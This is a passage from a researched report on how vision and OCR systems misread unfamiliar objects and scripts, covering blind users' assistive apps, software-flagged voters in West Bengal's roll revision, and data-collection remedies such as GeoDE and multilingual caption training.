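All of these checks depend on the user having handled the object before. An imported can that the user has never bought feels like any other can, and print feels much the same in every language. The owner of the Apsara shirt could rely on memory, but they might have believed the same description in a clothes shop. Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Jawahar (2025) note in *Are We There Yet?* that banknotes are also hard to identify by touch because they lack consistent tactile markings.

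Participants also asked sighted people to check descriptions. One was unsure about a vending machine that Be My AI had described in a staff room, and a colleague confirmed that it was there. For important matters, participants asked friends or relatives they trusted. But checking the description of a Korean letter requires someone who reads Korean, and most bystanders in the United States don't. Those who do may be close relatives, and the user may not want to show them a bank statement or a medical letter.

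Some participants compared the results of two apps or devices, but this didn't always settle the question. One got different answers from TapTapSee and Seeing AI about whether a room contained a clock or a hat, and still didn't know which was right. To check the extension number that Be My AI had read from their office phone, another participant dialled it and reached the school counsellor.

A second app is less useful for an unfamiliar script or object because it may have the same gap, as the two apps did with Korean. Agreement between apps is also weak evidence if their developers trained them on similar data. In the Dollar Street test, all six systems labelled the soap from Nepal as food, so a user who compared two of them would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

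Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how well people catch errors in easier conditions. Twelve blind or low-vision people used a specially built app at home to identify 15 packaged groceries, such as Cheetos, Coca-Cola and dried dill. They had a list of the products and could handle each one, and the app answered "Don't know" when its confidence was low. Participants still caught only about half of the app's errors on average, and did not do significantly better when they repeated the task.

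Some of those participants had said in interviews that they had no difficulty identifying errors. People can only describe the errors they noticed, so interviews like those of Alharbi and colleagues may give too favourable a picture. Some everyday tasks would be easier than identifying these groceries, which included two flavours of the same canned drink that are hard to tell apart by touch. But the products were common American ones on a known list, and people would probably catch fewer errors with products they had never encountered.

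### Confidence ratings and complaints

Participants disagreed about whether apps should report a confidence level with each result. One, whose cat an app had identified as a rattlesnake, would have liked to hear something like "10% rattlesnake". Another said that a low confidence score for a document would save time, because they would know to find a person to read it instead. A third preferred words such as "uncertain" to numbers, and wanted to know which part of the document they applied to. Some thought such warnings were especially important for Be My AI, because its human-sounding answers might encourage too much trust.

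Others saw little use in ratings. One participant only cared whether the app worked and had no time for extra information. Another objected that an app can't measure its own accuracy, since it has no correct copy of the document to check its reading against.

This objection is partly right. Developers can test an app on documents whose text they know, and adjust its confidence ratings until about 80% of the results rated at 80% are correct. The ratings are then reliable for documents like those in the test, but not necessarily for others. A program trained only on Latin letters could match an Arabic letter to the Latin one it most resembles, and give that wrong result a high rating. Confidence ratings may therefore be least reliable for unfamiliar scripts, where users also have the fewest other ways to check.

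Participants also wanted to question results, as they do with sighted helpers. If a helper says a shirt is blue, the blind person can ask whether it is dark or light blue. At the time, Seeing AI gave a description but did not accept follow-up questions. Be My AI accepted replies, with mixed results. When the participant who had been given the wrong extension number reported the mistake, Be My AI returned an apology. The participant believed that such corrections improve the system, but the study offers no evidence that they changed the underlying model.

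Another participant asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" it had described in a photo was really a white cane, and the system still called it a hiking pole. This error may have a similar cause to the Apsara one. Gesu India, Grayson and colleagues list white canes, braille stickers and talking watches among the objects that are rare or absent in datasets made by sighted people.

Participants had different ideas about how to report errors. One suggested a short pop-up that users could skip, while another used Seeing AI so often that a request for feedback after every scan would be maddening. A third considered feedback work and wanted companies to pay for it. One participant also pointed out that some blind people can't type and need other ways to respond. The same participant wanted developers to fix errors about race and ethnicity rather than have the app explain them.

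People can only complain about errors they notice. A company that relies on complaints will probably hear a lot about misread English packaging and much less about invented text in Khmer, even if the Khmer errors are far more common.

The sample was small and unrepresentative. The researchers chose participants partly for their diversity from more than 300 people who answered a recruitment survey, and only one participant was over 65. Because they lived in the United States, participants could often fall back on English. The apps have also changed since the interviews. Alharbi and colleagues note that Seeing AI and TapTapSee have added features based on large language models.

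### Newer apps and models

*Accessibility evaluation of major assistive mobile applications available for the visually impaired* (2024) compares the apps Seeing AI, Envision, Supersense and Google's Lookout. All four were available in several languages, but only Lookout could read text in an Indian language. The languages offered in an app's menus are therefore not a reliable guide to the languages it can read.

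Even a perfect transcription is little help to a blind person if the phone can't pronounce it. The Wire's *Accessible Futures, Unequal Present*, which draws on research with visually impaired people in South Asia, calls for good OCR and text-to-speech software in Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, as well as affordable tools that work offline.

Lists of supported languages are a less useful guide when an app sends photos to a vision-language model, because the model may produce an answer for any script. GPT-4.1, for example, returned Khmer letters but almost never an accurate sentence. With a model like this, a Khmer speaker who got nothing from an app in 2023 might now hear fluent Khmer that isn't on the page.

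Models did much better with the everyday photos in *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations* (Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues, 2024). The study used VizWiz, a collection of photos that blind people had taken and asked questions about. People from many countries picked out photos related to their own culture, and the study kept 324 photos, covering 60 cultures, on which at least two people agreed. Six models then captioned them.

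In a sample of 100 photos, raters judged more than 90% of the captions from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro accurate. More than half of the captions from the older models BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP were inaccurate. GPT-4o and Gemini could usually identify foods and drinks such as matcha, kimchi and the Indian wafer lijjat papad, and could read packaging in several scripts.

The 90% may be too high for cultural objects in general. The instructions suggested looking for things like food brands and currency, so many of the photos probably had a name printed on the object. The raters also preferred human-written captions with cultural details to captions from any of the models.

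Arab banknotes were among the hardest subjects for the models, which confused notes from Bahrain, Jordan and Egypt but were reliable on Western and East Asian currencies. Such a mistake can cost blind users money, and they may not be able to detect it by touch.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried GPT-4's image descriptions in the Be My Eyes app. One photo showed sambar, a South Indian stew of lentils and vegetables. The description called it soup rather than sambar and listed "possibly meats" among the ingredients. This might lead a vegetarian to turn down the food, although the word "possibly" at least signals that the model may be wrong.

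The researchers also surveyed 60 people with impaired vision, not necessarily blind, whom they recruited online, about what they wanted from captions. Participants rated cultural information 4.1 out of 5 for helpfulness and 3.9 for importance, on a scale starting at 1. They also tended to prefer short captions. A model that knows the right name can satisfy both preferences, since "sambar" is shorter and more informative than a list of possible ingredients. The survey doesn't show which kinds of cultural detail matter most.

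Asking a model for cultural information can make its captions longer without making them more useful. GPT-4o and Gemini tended to add vague remarks, such as that a label was "hinting at the drink's cultural origin". Even so, for four of the six models, raters preferred the captions written with such a prompt.

Blind users still need to check descriptions from vision-language models, although newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. According to *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), users of Be My AI relied on their own judgement or on sighted people when its descriptions were inaccurate or missed the context.

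### Users in India and Kenya

*Exploring the Experiences of Individuals Who are Blind or Low-Vision* (India, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-day diary study of seven people in India who used Seeing AI, Lookout or Supersense. They recorded 67 attempts to identify an object, find one or explore a scene, and considered 41 unsuccessful. In 22 of those 41, the app misidentified the object. Searches for a particular object failed most often, in 20 of 25 attempts.

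Culture probably explains only a small part of this. Most of the objects were things people own everywhere, such as laptops, keys, water bottles and earphones. The participants shared 33 screenshots from failed attempts, and 19 had problems they had not been aware of, such as poor lighting or an object outside the frame. One person who failed in all ten attempts was surprised to learn that the object had been completely out of view in five.

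The other 14 screenshots were clear and showed the whole object, so the software was more likely at fault. In interviews, participants also said the apps did worse on things specific to India. One found Lookout less useful there, but was pleased that it recognized poha, a dish of flattened rice. Another wanted an app that could identify the items in an Indian kitchen.

The study had no comparison group in another country, and participants staged most of the tasks for the diary, so it can't show how much worse the apps work in India. Phones may also contribute to any difference. More than 90% of Indian smartphone users have Android phones. When Gesu India, Grayson and colleagues adapted an object-finding app from the iPhone to Android, the cameras were worse on average and the app lost its automatic light for dark rooms.

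The seven participants probably had an easier time than most blind people in India. They all had university degrees, stable internet access and good English. In daily life they used the apps mainly to read text, such as medicine labels. Five used Seeing AI or Supersense, neither of which could read any Indian language in the 2024 comparison. A person who knows only Hindi would get much less from these apps.

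Outdoors, image-reading systems may struggle with unfamiliar streets as well as unfamiliar objects. Africanews' *Phone app helps Kenya's visually impaired get around* (2026) describes Sightra, whose developers tested its image-recognition models on roads in Nairobi. They argue that a model tested mainly on smoother roads and more predictable pavements might not recognize what people encounter in Kenya. This is plausible, but the developers are making a claim about their own product, and it doesn't show that the app is safer than others.

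### How the errors harm users

The errors cause several kinds of harm, and users don't notice all of them equally easily.

| Harm | Example | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Two apps get nothing from a Korean text | Yes |
| False information | An app turns January 10 into October 1 | Often not |
| Insult | An app calls an Apsara an animal | Only if they know what the picture shows |
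| Extra labour | A shopper spends six minutes finding a barcode | Yes |
| Dependence on others | A Khmer speaker needs a relative to read a letter | Yes |

False information is probably the most dangerous kind of error, because people may act on it. A user who doesn't recognize that an insulting description is wrong may also repeat it to others.

Extra labour and dependence are partly alternatives, because a user can either spend time on several apps and photos or ask somebody. In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind or low-vision people and found that AI tools are starting to replace requests to other people, such as asking a relative to read a label. The participants want these tools to disclose uncertainty and to support independence safely. People whose language the tools can't read will benefit less from this change and will have to keep asking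 others for help.

But asking for help means different things in different places. Five of the seven participants in India felt uncomfortable using the apps around sighted friends and relatives, some of whom took the app use as a sign that the participant no longer needed them. Participants felt at ease with blind friends and enjoyed trying the apps together.

Using an app in public caused other problems. Four participants feared that somebody would steal the phone while they held it out, and three avoided using the camera because bystanders might think they were filming. One stopped using his app at a railway station after a woman asked whether he was recording her. Taking more photos to check an uncertain result makes both problems worse.

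Another participant had been cheated over money and used an app to check groceries and receipts. He didn't use it at a local shop run by a family friend because doing so would have felt like "breaking someone's trust", a concern that a more accurate app would not have removed.

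## Voters flagged after India's old paper rolls were read by software

In West Bengal, an Indian state with about 77 million voters, officials summoned millions of people partly because of how software had processed a voter list from 2002. Unlike blind users, who choose the apps they rely on and can stop using them, these voters had no say in the software's use.

The Election Commission of India began a Special Intensive Revision of the country's voter rolls in Bihar in June 2025 and extended it to West Bengal that November. The revision aimed to remove people who had died, had moved away or were not citizens, and to add eligible voters who were missing. Voters in West Bengal had to show that they or a relative had been on the 2002 roll, a step the Commission called mapping. The Commission had promised that people who passed this step would not need to submit documents.

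### From the paper roll to the hearing

The Reporters’ Collective, a group of investigative journalists, reconstructed the process from internal records and interviews with officials:

1. The Commission digitised the 2002 rolls, most of which were in Bengali.
2. Software converted the Bengali names into English letters.
3. Local officials, called booth-level officers, typed in the details from voters' 2025 forms.
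4. Software compared the forms with the old roll and flagged mismatches as "logical discrepancies".
5. Registration officers signed notices summoning the flagged voters to hearings.

The software flagged a voter if a relative's name differed from the one on the old roll, if the voter's recorded gender didn't fit their name, or if more than six people claimed the same parent. It also flagged unlikely age gaps between parent and child. The Reporters' Collective gives the accepted gap as 15 to 45 years, but an order in the Supreme Court of India's *Mostari Banu v. Election Commission of India* (2026) mentions gaps of more than 50 years. When asked for the definition of "logical discrepancy", the Commission said it had no such information, according to The News Minute's *ECI has no record of what constitutes 'logical discrepancy' in SIR*.

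A mid-December 2025 summary obtained by The Reporters' Collective lists 13.1 million flagged voters in West Bengal, or 17.11% of the total, and 23.5 million, or 41.22%, in Madhya Pradesh, a mostly Hindi-speaking state. By early January, officials in West Bengal were giving figures of between 9.1 and 9.5 million, but the Supreme Court's order of January 19 gave the number flagged there as about 13.6 million. None of these sources explains the difference.

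In a letter to district officials on December 29, the state's electoral office acknowledged "sporadic errors in conversion of the 2002 electoral rolls into CSV", a simple format for tables. The letter concerned a separate group, the 3.2 million "unmapped" voters whom the software could not link to the old roll at all. It is good evidence that conversion errors affected voters, but it gives no error rate and doesn't show how many of the 13.1 million flags had the same cause.

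The Election Commission may not know how accurate the digitisation was. A senior state-level official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody knew whether it was 95% or 60% accurate in different states. The journalists asked the Commission whether it had tested the accuracy and got no reply.

### How a low error rate affects names

The official didn't specify whether "95% accurate" referred to characters, names or whole records. If it referred to names, 5% of them were wrong, but if it referred to characters, most names probably contained an error.

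Suppose that software reads a 20-character name with a character error rate (CER) of 2%, and that each character has the same chance of being wrong, whatever happens to the others. The chance of at least one error in the name is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 33%

At a CER of 0.5%, it is still about 10%. The table also shows the case where two such names, for example the voter's and the father's, must both be right.

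| CER | Error in one 20-character name | Error in at least one of two names |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 64% | 87% |

Real errors tend to cluster, because a stain or a bad scan spoils several neighbouring characters at once, so they affect fewer names than scattered errors would. In the extreme case, where some names are entirely wrong and all the others perfect, a character error rate of 2% would affect only 2% of names. The true share of names affected would lie between 2% and 33%.

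These figures show how few reading errors could produce a large number of flags, though they are not estimates for West Bengal, because the Commission has published neither the software's name nor its error rate. *First phase of SIR flags major inconsistencies in Bengal voter list*, a report from the news agency PTI published in The Week, quotes an official who counted 8.5 million voters with a wrong or mismatched father's name, 11.09% of the total. If errors were independent and the software required an exact match on a 20-character name, a character error rate of about 0.6% would produce that share. A rate that low would be hard to achieve on old Bengali print, since the best of the fourteen models in GlotOCR Bench transcribed only 73% of clean Bengali sentences near-perfectly.

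The same 11.09% could arise without any reading errors if enough families had spelled their names differently in 2002 and 2025. The number of mismatches alone doesn't show what caused them.

### Separating reading errors from other causes

Most of the best-documented cases did not involve misread letters. *Xalxo* is a common surname among the Oraon, a tribal community, and most of them spell it that way in English. The software transliterated the Bengali spelling as *Khalkho*, which is how it sounds, and then treated *Khalkho* and *Xalxo* as different names. Because the error is in the transliteration, a program that read every Bengali letter correctly would still make it.

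In *Logical discrepancy*, Bhaumik describes several other cases from January 2026. A college professor, Bidit Mukherjee, received a notice because the roll gave his father's surname as Mukhopadhyay. Mukherjee is a shorter form of the same surname and dates from British rule. The legislator Bayron Biswas and his brothers received notices because the software had treated their father, Babar Ali Biswas, and five other men with the same name as one person with too many children.

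The actor Manali Dey had to prove that her father Nitai was the Netai on the 2002 roll. In Bengali the names, নিতাই and নেতাই, differ by one vowel sign. OCR software could have confused the signs, but a clerk could also have typed the wrong one in 2002, or somebody could have made the mistake later while entering the name in English. Only the original page would show which of these happened, and Bhaumik doesn't report what is on it.

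| Mismatch | Probable source | Would perfect OCR have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nitai and Netai | Reading, typing or transliteration | Possibly |
| Xalxo and Khalkho | Transliteration | No |
| Mukherjee and Mukhopadhyay | Two customary forms of a surname | No |
| Tapan Kumar Roy and Tapan Roy | Omitted middle name | No |
| Six men named Babar Ali Biswas | Matching software merged them | No |
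| Parent more than 50 years older | Age rule | Only if the software misread an age |

The last row matters because software can misread numbers as well as names. The Bengali digit for four, ৪, looks like an 8. If a program read a 40-year-old father's age in the 2002 roll as 80, his 20-year-old son would appear to be 60 years younger and would fail the age test. There is no evidence of how often this happened, but some age flags may have come from misread digits rather than the rules.

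Similar errors turned up elsewhere in India. Mohan (2026), in *My fight to remain on the voter list*, describes helping voters in Bengaluru, where the Commission's database listed the Tamil name Sagaya Mary as Sahaya Merry. Tamil uses one letter for the sounds *k*, *g* and *h*, so at least the change from *g* to *h* looks like transliteration. The database also gave a 53-year-old man's age as 35. Swapped digits are a typical typing mistake, and OCR rarely makes them.

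How many flags each cause produced is largely unknown. PTI reported 8.5 million name mismatches, about 65% of the 13.1 million flagged voters. A later breakdown in *West Bengal Voter List* shows 5.1 million name mismatches among 9.15 million cases, or 56%. Roughly a third to almost a half of the flagged voters were therefore flagged only for other reasons, such as family size, ages or gender. Nobody has published how many of the name mismatches came from misread letters, transliteration or genuine variation.

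The only estimate that comes close is from a party to the dispute, the West Bengal government, then run by the Trinamool Congress (TMC), which opposed the revision. Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR* reports that Shyam Divan, a lawyer for the state, told the Supreme Court in February that nearly 7 million cases came from minor variations in names, such as Dutta and Datta. He said many of these arose when Bengali names were put into English. His figure is about half of the 13.6 million, but it also includes variations that didn't come from transliteration.

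The state's chief minister at the time, Mamata Banerjee of the TMC, put more of the blame on image reading. In a letter summarized in ThePrint's *AI-driven digitisation errors causing widespread hardship during SIR* (2026), she wrote that AI tools had introduced serious errors when digitising the 2002 list. Her claim is also partisan, and ThePrint's report gives no figures to support it. The December 29 letter makes such errors plausible, though its word "sporadic" suggests far fewer than Banerjee implied.

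Comparing the digitised version of a random sample of flagged names with the scanned pages would give an estimate of the share of reading errors. The Commission has not published such a comparison. The West Bengal case is strong evidence that small name differences can put voters at risk, but without that comparison it tells us little about how well the software read Bengali.

### The decision to summon people

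A database mismatch doesn't by itself require anyone to attend a hearing. When the software wrongly marked people as unmapped, officials could look for them on the paper roll and tell them not to come. For logical discrepancies, officials were at first supposed to resolve minor errors themselves, but in practice they mostly sent notices to everyone flagged.

One reason was the workload. Registration officers in Kolkata and Nadia district told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. An officer signing 4,000 alone in eight hours would have about seven seconds for each. Another reason was fear of making a mistake, which led one booth-level officer to give notices to everyone on the list, even where the names differed by a syllable. Another officer said that half the people summoned in his area could have stayed at home if he had been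 allowed to choose.

By law, the registration officer decides whether to clear a voter after a hearing. But in another investigation, The Reporters' Collective found that a change to the Commission's software made these officers wait for approval from more senior officials first.

Better OCR would have reduced the number of people affected by these procedural choices, but would not have changed the choices themselves. The size of the reduction depends on the share of flags caused by reading errors, which is unknown.

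### The Commission's account

The Commission denied that software was making the decisions, telling the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that officers signed them after considering each case. Officials interviewed by The Reporters' Collective contradicted this, but most of them spoke anonymously and came from a few districts. A senior official in the state office said officers gave a command to print all the notices for an area, and that whether this counted as considering each case was "a question of degree".

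The Commission also argued that many of the flags revealed real problems. A news report held by Kerala Law Academy (2026) quotes an affidavit in which the Commission said two voters appeared to have more than 200 children each and seven appeared to have more than 100. The Commission called many such links "scientifically impossible". Officials quoted in *Bengal Voter Roll Scandal* blamed fake voters, who they said had linked themselves to unrelated people on the old roll.

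Nobody has 200 children, so those records were wrong. But they don't prove fraud, because merging people with the same name can also produce impossible families, as it did with the six Biswases. Some of these cases could be fraud and others software errors, and the affidavit's totals don't show how many there are of each.

The Commission had earlier been more sceptical of this kind of software. During the revision in Bihar, it stopped using a program that looked for duplicate voters. It told the court that the program's accuracy was "variable" and that many of the suspected duplicates were not real ones.

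### The Supreme Court's response

The Supreme Court allowed the revision to continue but added safeguards. Its January 19 order required officials to display the names of flagged voters in public places, give them ten more days to respond, and let a representative attend on their behalf. On February 4, Chief Justice Surya Kant said that spelling variations occur all over India and that genuine voters must not be left out because of them. He also thought it impractical to withdraw notices already sent.

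Justice Joymalya Bagchi was more critical of the software. According to Live Law's *West Bengal SIR* (2026), he called its tools "very restrictive" at a hearing on February 9 and said they were "eliminating natural differences". He mentioned the surnames Roy and Ray, and people sent notices because the middle name Kumar was missing. When the Commission's lawyer said that properly mapped voters faced no questions, Bagchi replied that the notices were for mapped people. He accepted that some discrepancies might be real.

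By then the state government and the Commission were blaming each other for the delays. In an order of February 20, the Supreme Court of India described a "trust deficit" between them and handed the undecided cases to judges. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Modifies Its Order In West Bengal SIR Matter* (2026) reports that 250 judges faced about 8 million cases and would need 80 days at their current pace. At 400 cases a day, each judge would have little time to consider whether two spellings refer to the same man. The court then allowed lower-ranking judges to help.

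On May 27, the court upheld the revision in Bihar as lawful and proportionate in *Association For Democratic Reforms v. Election Commission of India*, a judgment by Chief Justice Kant (2026). The court allowed the Commission to make a limited inquiry into citizenship when deciding who may vote, but held that removal from the roll does not make a person a non-citizen. If the Commission doubts someone's citizenship, it has to refer the case to the central government.

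The May judgment didn't settle whether the matching software's flags were legal, because the Commission had not used them in Bihar. When the Commission's lawyer suggested in October that the court had approved every step, the judges disagreed. Debayan Roy reports in *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR* that Bagchi said the court had allowed the flags in West Bengal only as an interim measure.

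### Who was flagged

Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, examined the rolls published in early 2026 for two constituencies in Kolkata. The rolls listed 352,287 voters, of whom 39,604 (11.2%) were marked "under adjudication" and could not vote until an official cleared them. Alt News inferred each voter's religion from their full name.

| Constituency | Muslim share of all voters | Muslim share of voters under adjudication |
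|---|---|---|
| Bhabanipur | 21.9% | 51.8% |
| Ballygunge | 54.3% | about 75% |
| Both | 39.5% | 66.5% |

Muslim voters were 3.1 times as likely as Hindu voters to be under adjudication. Some of the inferences about religion will be wrong, but Alt News rated 93.9% of the inferences for voters under adjudication as high-confidence, and random mistakes would tend to make the difference look smaller. The larger limitation is that the analysis covers only two of the state's 294 constituencies, both in the capital.

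Statewide figures show a similar pattern. Scroll.in's *Muslims accounted for 70% of 27 lakh voters under adjudication* (2026) reports a Sabar Institute analysis of 2.7 million voters. According to Mohan, Muslims make up 27% of the state's population and about 34% of all the names removed from its rolls. Many names were removed for other reasons, such as death or a change of address. The difference between 34% of removals and 70% of voters under adjudication suggests that the discrepancy checks affected Muslims far more disproportionately than the rest of the revision did.

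It is harder to say why Muslim voters were flagged. Several Muslim names have common short forms in English, such as Md for Mohammed and Sk for Sheikh, and the software treated these as mismatches. Families with more children were more likely to exceed the limit of six, and common names were more likely to be merged. Opponents of the revision allege that the Commission targeted Muslims because few of them vote for the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India. The Commission attributes the flags to fake voters who had attached themselves to other people's families.

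The Reporters' Collective noticed that Malda and Murshidabad, two Muslim-majority districts on the border with Bangladesh, at first had few unmapped voters but later had some of the highest numbers of logical discrepancies. Most people there could evidently be linked to the 2002 roll. This makes it less likely that large numbers were recent arrivals, unless, as the Commission says, many had claimed false relatives. A count of each kind of flag by religion would help to distinguish between these explanations. For example, if Muslims were over-represented mainly among name mismatches, the treatment of names would be the most likely cause. Alt News had only the adjudication mark, which doesn't show why a voter was flagged.

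The Commission had published the rolls as page images, so Alt News had to turn them back into text before analyzing them. It ran two AI models independently on 558 files and compared their results record by record. Computing cost about $141, or about 0.04 cents per voter, not counting earlier experiments and unpaid help from experts. Alt News now estimates that the cheapest method would cost about $55 per constituency, or about $16,000 for the entire state.

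This doesn't prove that the Commission could have read the 2002 rolls as cheaply, since those were older and some of the scans were poor. Two models can also misread a letter in the same way. But officials could have checked by eye the names that the models read differently, and the cost of a second reading is a weak reason not to have tried one.

### Appeals and consequences up to December 2026

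In April, the Commission told the Supreme Court that judges had rejected 47% of the claims they reviewed, Debayan Roy (2026) reports in *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*. If that is right, slightly more than half of the flagged voters whose cases reached a judge had a valid claim. Some of those rejected may also have been eligible but lacked the documents to prove a family link from 2002.

In August, however, the Supreme Court heard that over 90% of decided appeals from excluded voters had gone in the voters' favour (Jain 2026, *West Bengal SIR*). Voters with good evidence may have been the first to get a decision, so the rate could fall as tribunals work through the rest. Still, the rate so far suggests that the earlier reviews wrongly excluded a substantial number of people.

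The tribunals had dealt with 126,194 appeals by September 21, while 3.7 million were pending, according to Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate* (2026). Many of the pending appeals seek to have other people removed. Hindustan Times' *81% pleas before Bengal post-SIR tribunals seek cuts, not inclusion* (2026) puts appeals by excluded voters at about 700,000, but Mohan and other reports from October give about 2.2 million. The tribunals were set up in the spring, and at the pace they had kept until September, even 700,000 appeals would take them almost three years.

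In April, the BJP won control of West Bengal for the first time. Whether the revision affected the result is disputed, and Hindustan Times' *Amid 'vote chori' row, poll body's Bengal data points to seats* (2026) notes that the TMC won all five of the seats with the most deletions. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI’s Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls* puts total deletions in the state at 8.39 million. It also lists municipal elections for December 7. Lawyers had asked the court to prioritize excluded voters before that vote.

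Anant Gupta's *Why a scholar of citizenship is taking on Bengal SIR exclusions* (2026) reports that the new state government has excluded deleted voters from welfare schemes while their appeals are pending. AsiaOne's *Deleted from India's voter rolls, some Muslims face detention, deportation* (2026) reports that Sahida Fakir, 38, said plainclothes officers detained her in Mumbai in July while she was out buying vegetables. More than three months later, she was living in a village in Bangladesh, separated from her husband and two sons. There is no evidence that a misread name led to her removal.

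## What narrows the gap, and at what cost

The most direct remedy for a shortage of photos from some parts of the world is to pay people there to take more. This helps, but at about a dollar per photo it can't replace the web as a source of training data.

### Paying for photos from more places

Ramaswamy and colleagues built GeoDE mainly as a test, but they also used part of it for training. They trained a new last layer on an existing image encoder to name GeoDE's objects. They trained one version on 38,353 ImageNet photos. For the other, they replaced 29,820 of those with GeoDE photos, so the total stayed the same.

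Average accuracy on GeoDE photos kept back for testing rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Some of this improvement may have little to do with geography, because the photographers followed the same instructions for the training and test photos.

Dollar Street is a fairer test, and on the 13 kinds of object it shares with GeoDE, average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy on light fixtures rose from 36% to 63%, but it fell from 76% to 68% on dustbins and from 89% to 85% on stoves. GeoDE excludes charcoal stoves, which may explain part of the drop for stoves. The averages don't show whether poor homes gained more than rich ones.

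Training photos seem to help most in the setting they come from. On Dollar Street photos, a classifier trained on 250 other Dollar Street photos did as well as one trained on 3,000 from GeoDE. On GeoDE photos, even a classifier trained on 4,788 Dollar Street photos did worse than one trained on 250 from GeoDE. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a GeoDE photo is worth more than a Dollar Street photo. Both results also suggest that a developer who knows where an app's users live should start by collecting a few hundred photos there.

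Each GeoDE photo cost $1.08, which covered the photographers and the staff who checked their work, but not the researchers' time. The whole collection cost about $67,000. At the same price per photo, a dataset the size of the ImageNet competition's would cost about $1.4 million, and one the size of LAION-5B more than $6 billion. Commissioned photos are therefore practical for testing a model and for a final round of training, but not for training a large model from scratch.

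### Using captions in every language

A cheaper source of pictures is the web data that developers have been discarding. English-only filtering removes many images from outside the West, which developers could retain by keeping captions in all languages. The usual objection is that this lowers accuracy in English.

In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether it has to. They made lists of concepts from Wikipedia in 329 languages, adding WordNet entries for 31 of them. Software identified the language of each caption and looked for concepts on that language's list. It kept every caption that mentioned a rare concept and a sample of those that mentioned only common ones. Each language had its own cut-off between rare and common, because a cut-off suited to English would let a smaller language's common concepts crowd out its rare ones.

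English made up 44% of the resulting data. With a fixed amount of training, a model would therefore see fewer than half as many English captions as before. To avoid this, Chuang and colleagues increased the training from 12.8 billion image-caption pairs to 2.3 times as many:

2.3 × 12.8 billion × 44% ≈ 13 billion English pairs

The table shows how often the first choice of their larger model was correct.

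| Training captions | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Dollar Street | GeoDE | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 13 billion | 80.4% | 37.2% | 93.4% | 52.8% |
| All except English | 17 billion | 71.4% | 35.7% | 91.7% | 68.6% |
| All languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 37.2% | 94.3% | 65.8% |
| All languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 37.9% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

In the larger model, accuracy on ImageNet fell when the amount of training stayed the same but rose when it more than doubled. In a smaller model, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.8% even with the extra training. English accuracy doesn't have to fall, but in these experiments preventing the loss took both the larger model and the extra training.

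Recognition of landmarks improved by 16 points, but recognition of household goods improved by less than one. Pouget and colleagues had found a similar imbalance. A likely reason is that local people name a landmark when they post a photo of it, while few people in any language post and caption photos of household goods such as stoves.

Pouget and colleagues also tried training on global data first and then on English captions alone. This improved results on the cultural tests without lowering those on the standard Western ones. This approach may suit a developer who can't afford a larger model.

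Another option is to give rare languages more weight. Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together made up 0.8% of the web data that Wang and colleagues collected. They raised each to 1%, which meant showing the model Telugu captions about 28 times as often and Maori captions about 1,000 times as often. The model got better at matching pictures with captions in these languages, but slightly worse in the more common ones. Its results on English tests stayed about the same. Repeating a caption adds no new pictures, so this can't make up for things that nobody has photographed.

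Collecting more data of the same kind did little to narrow the accuracy gap between richer and poorer households. Wang and colleagues write that going to 100 billion pairs reduced differences in accuracy between groups. But on Dollar Street, the income gap narrowed noticeably only in their smallest model, from 32.5 points with one billion pairs to 29.0 with 100 billion. It barely changed in the largest model, from 32.2 to 32.1, and grew slightly in the middle one.

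*uCLIP* (2025) describes a way to add languages to an existing model with far fewer resources. It trains only a small connecting module, with over 99% fewer trainable parameters than earlier methods, and needs no captioned images because it uses English to link the new language to the images. A Telugu speaker could then search for pictures in Telugu, but the image encoder doesn't change, so it will still make errors on objects it handled badly before.

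### Making images of text

For OCR, developers can produce training images themselves. The process has five steps:

1. Collect typed text in the language and remove stray characters.
2. Choose fonts that cover all the characters.
3. Shape the text, which means working out how letters join, stack and carry marks, and draw it.
4. Damage the images with blur, rotation, noise or stains.
5. Train the OCR system on the images, with the original text as the correct answers.

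Synthetic training images are generated from existing text, so nobody has to transcribe them. *OCR Synthetic Benchmark Dataset for Indic Languages (2022)* reports that even a small number of fonts and texts could produce a model that matches or outperforms one trained on real images.

Iqbal and colleagues used four fonts and trained their Kashmiri system only on synthetic images. Its results show how much accuracy can drop on real pages.

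| Test material | Character error rate (CER) |
|---|---|
| Single words | 0.39% |
| Synthetic pages | 10.0% |
| Pages drawn by a web browser | 13.5% |
| Pages from a printed book | 18.5% |
| Damaged historical documents | 49.8% |

Error rises from words to pages partly because the system must first find the words. The later increases come more from how much the pages differ from the training images. Iqbal and colleagues advise against using the system in place of human transcription for cultural or legal documents.

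Mistakes in the shaping step are easy to miss. A common method of preparing Arabic text for rendering removed the Kashmiri vowel marks from the test images, which raised the same recogniser's error rate on pages from 10.2% to 35.2%. In another case, a missing piece of software left the images almost blank. Neither fault produced an error message, and the researchers found both only by looking at the images. Synthetic data saves the work of transcription, but someone who can read the script still has to check the images.

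*Nayana OCR* (Kolavi, P and Jain, 2025) started from about 14,000 English documents instead of text in the target language. Software found the blocks of text on each page, read and translated them, and put the translations back in the same places. This produced about 850,000 images in ten Indian languages, which the team used to retrain GOT-OCR, a small model for English and Chinese.

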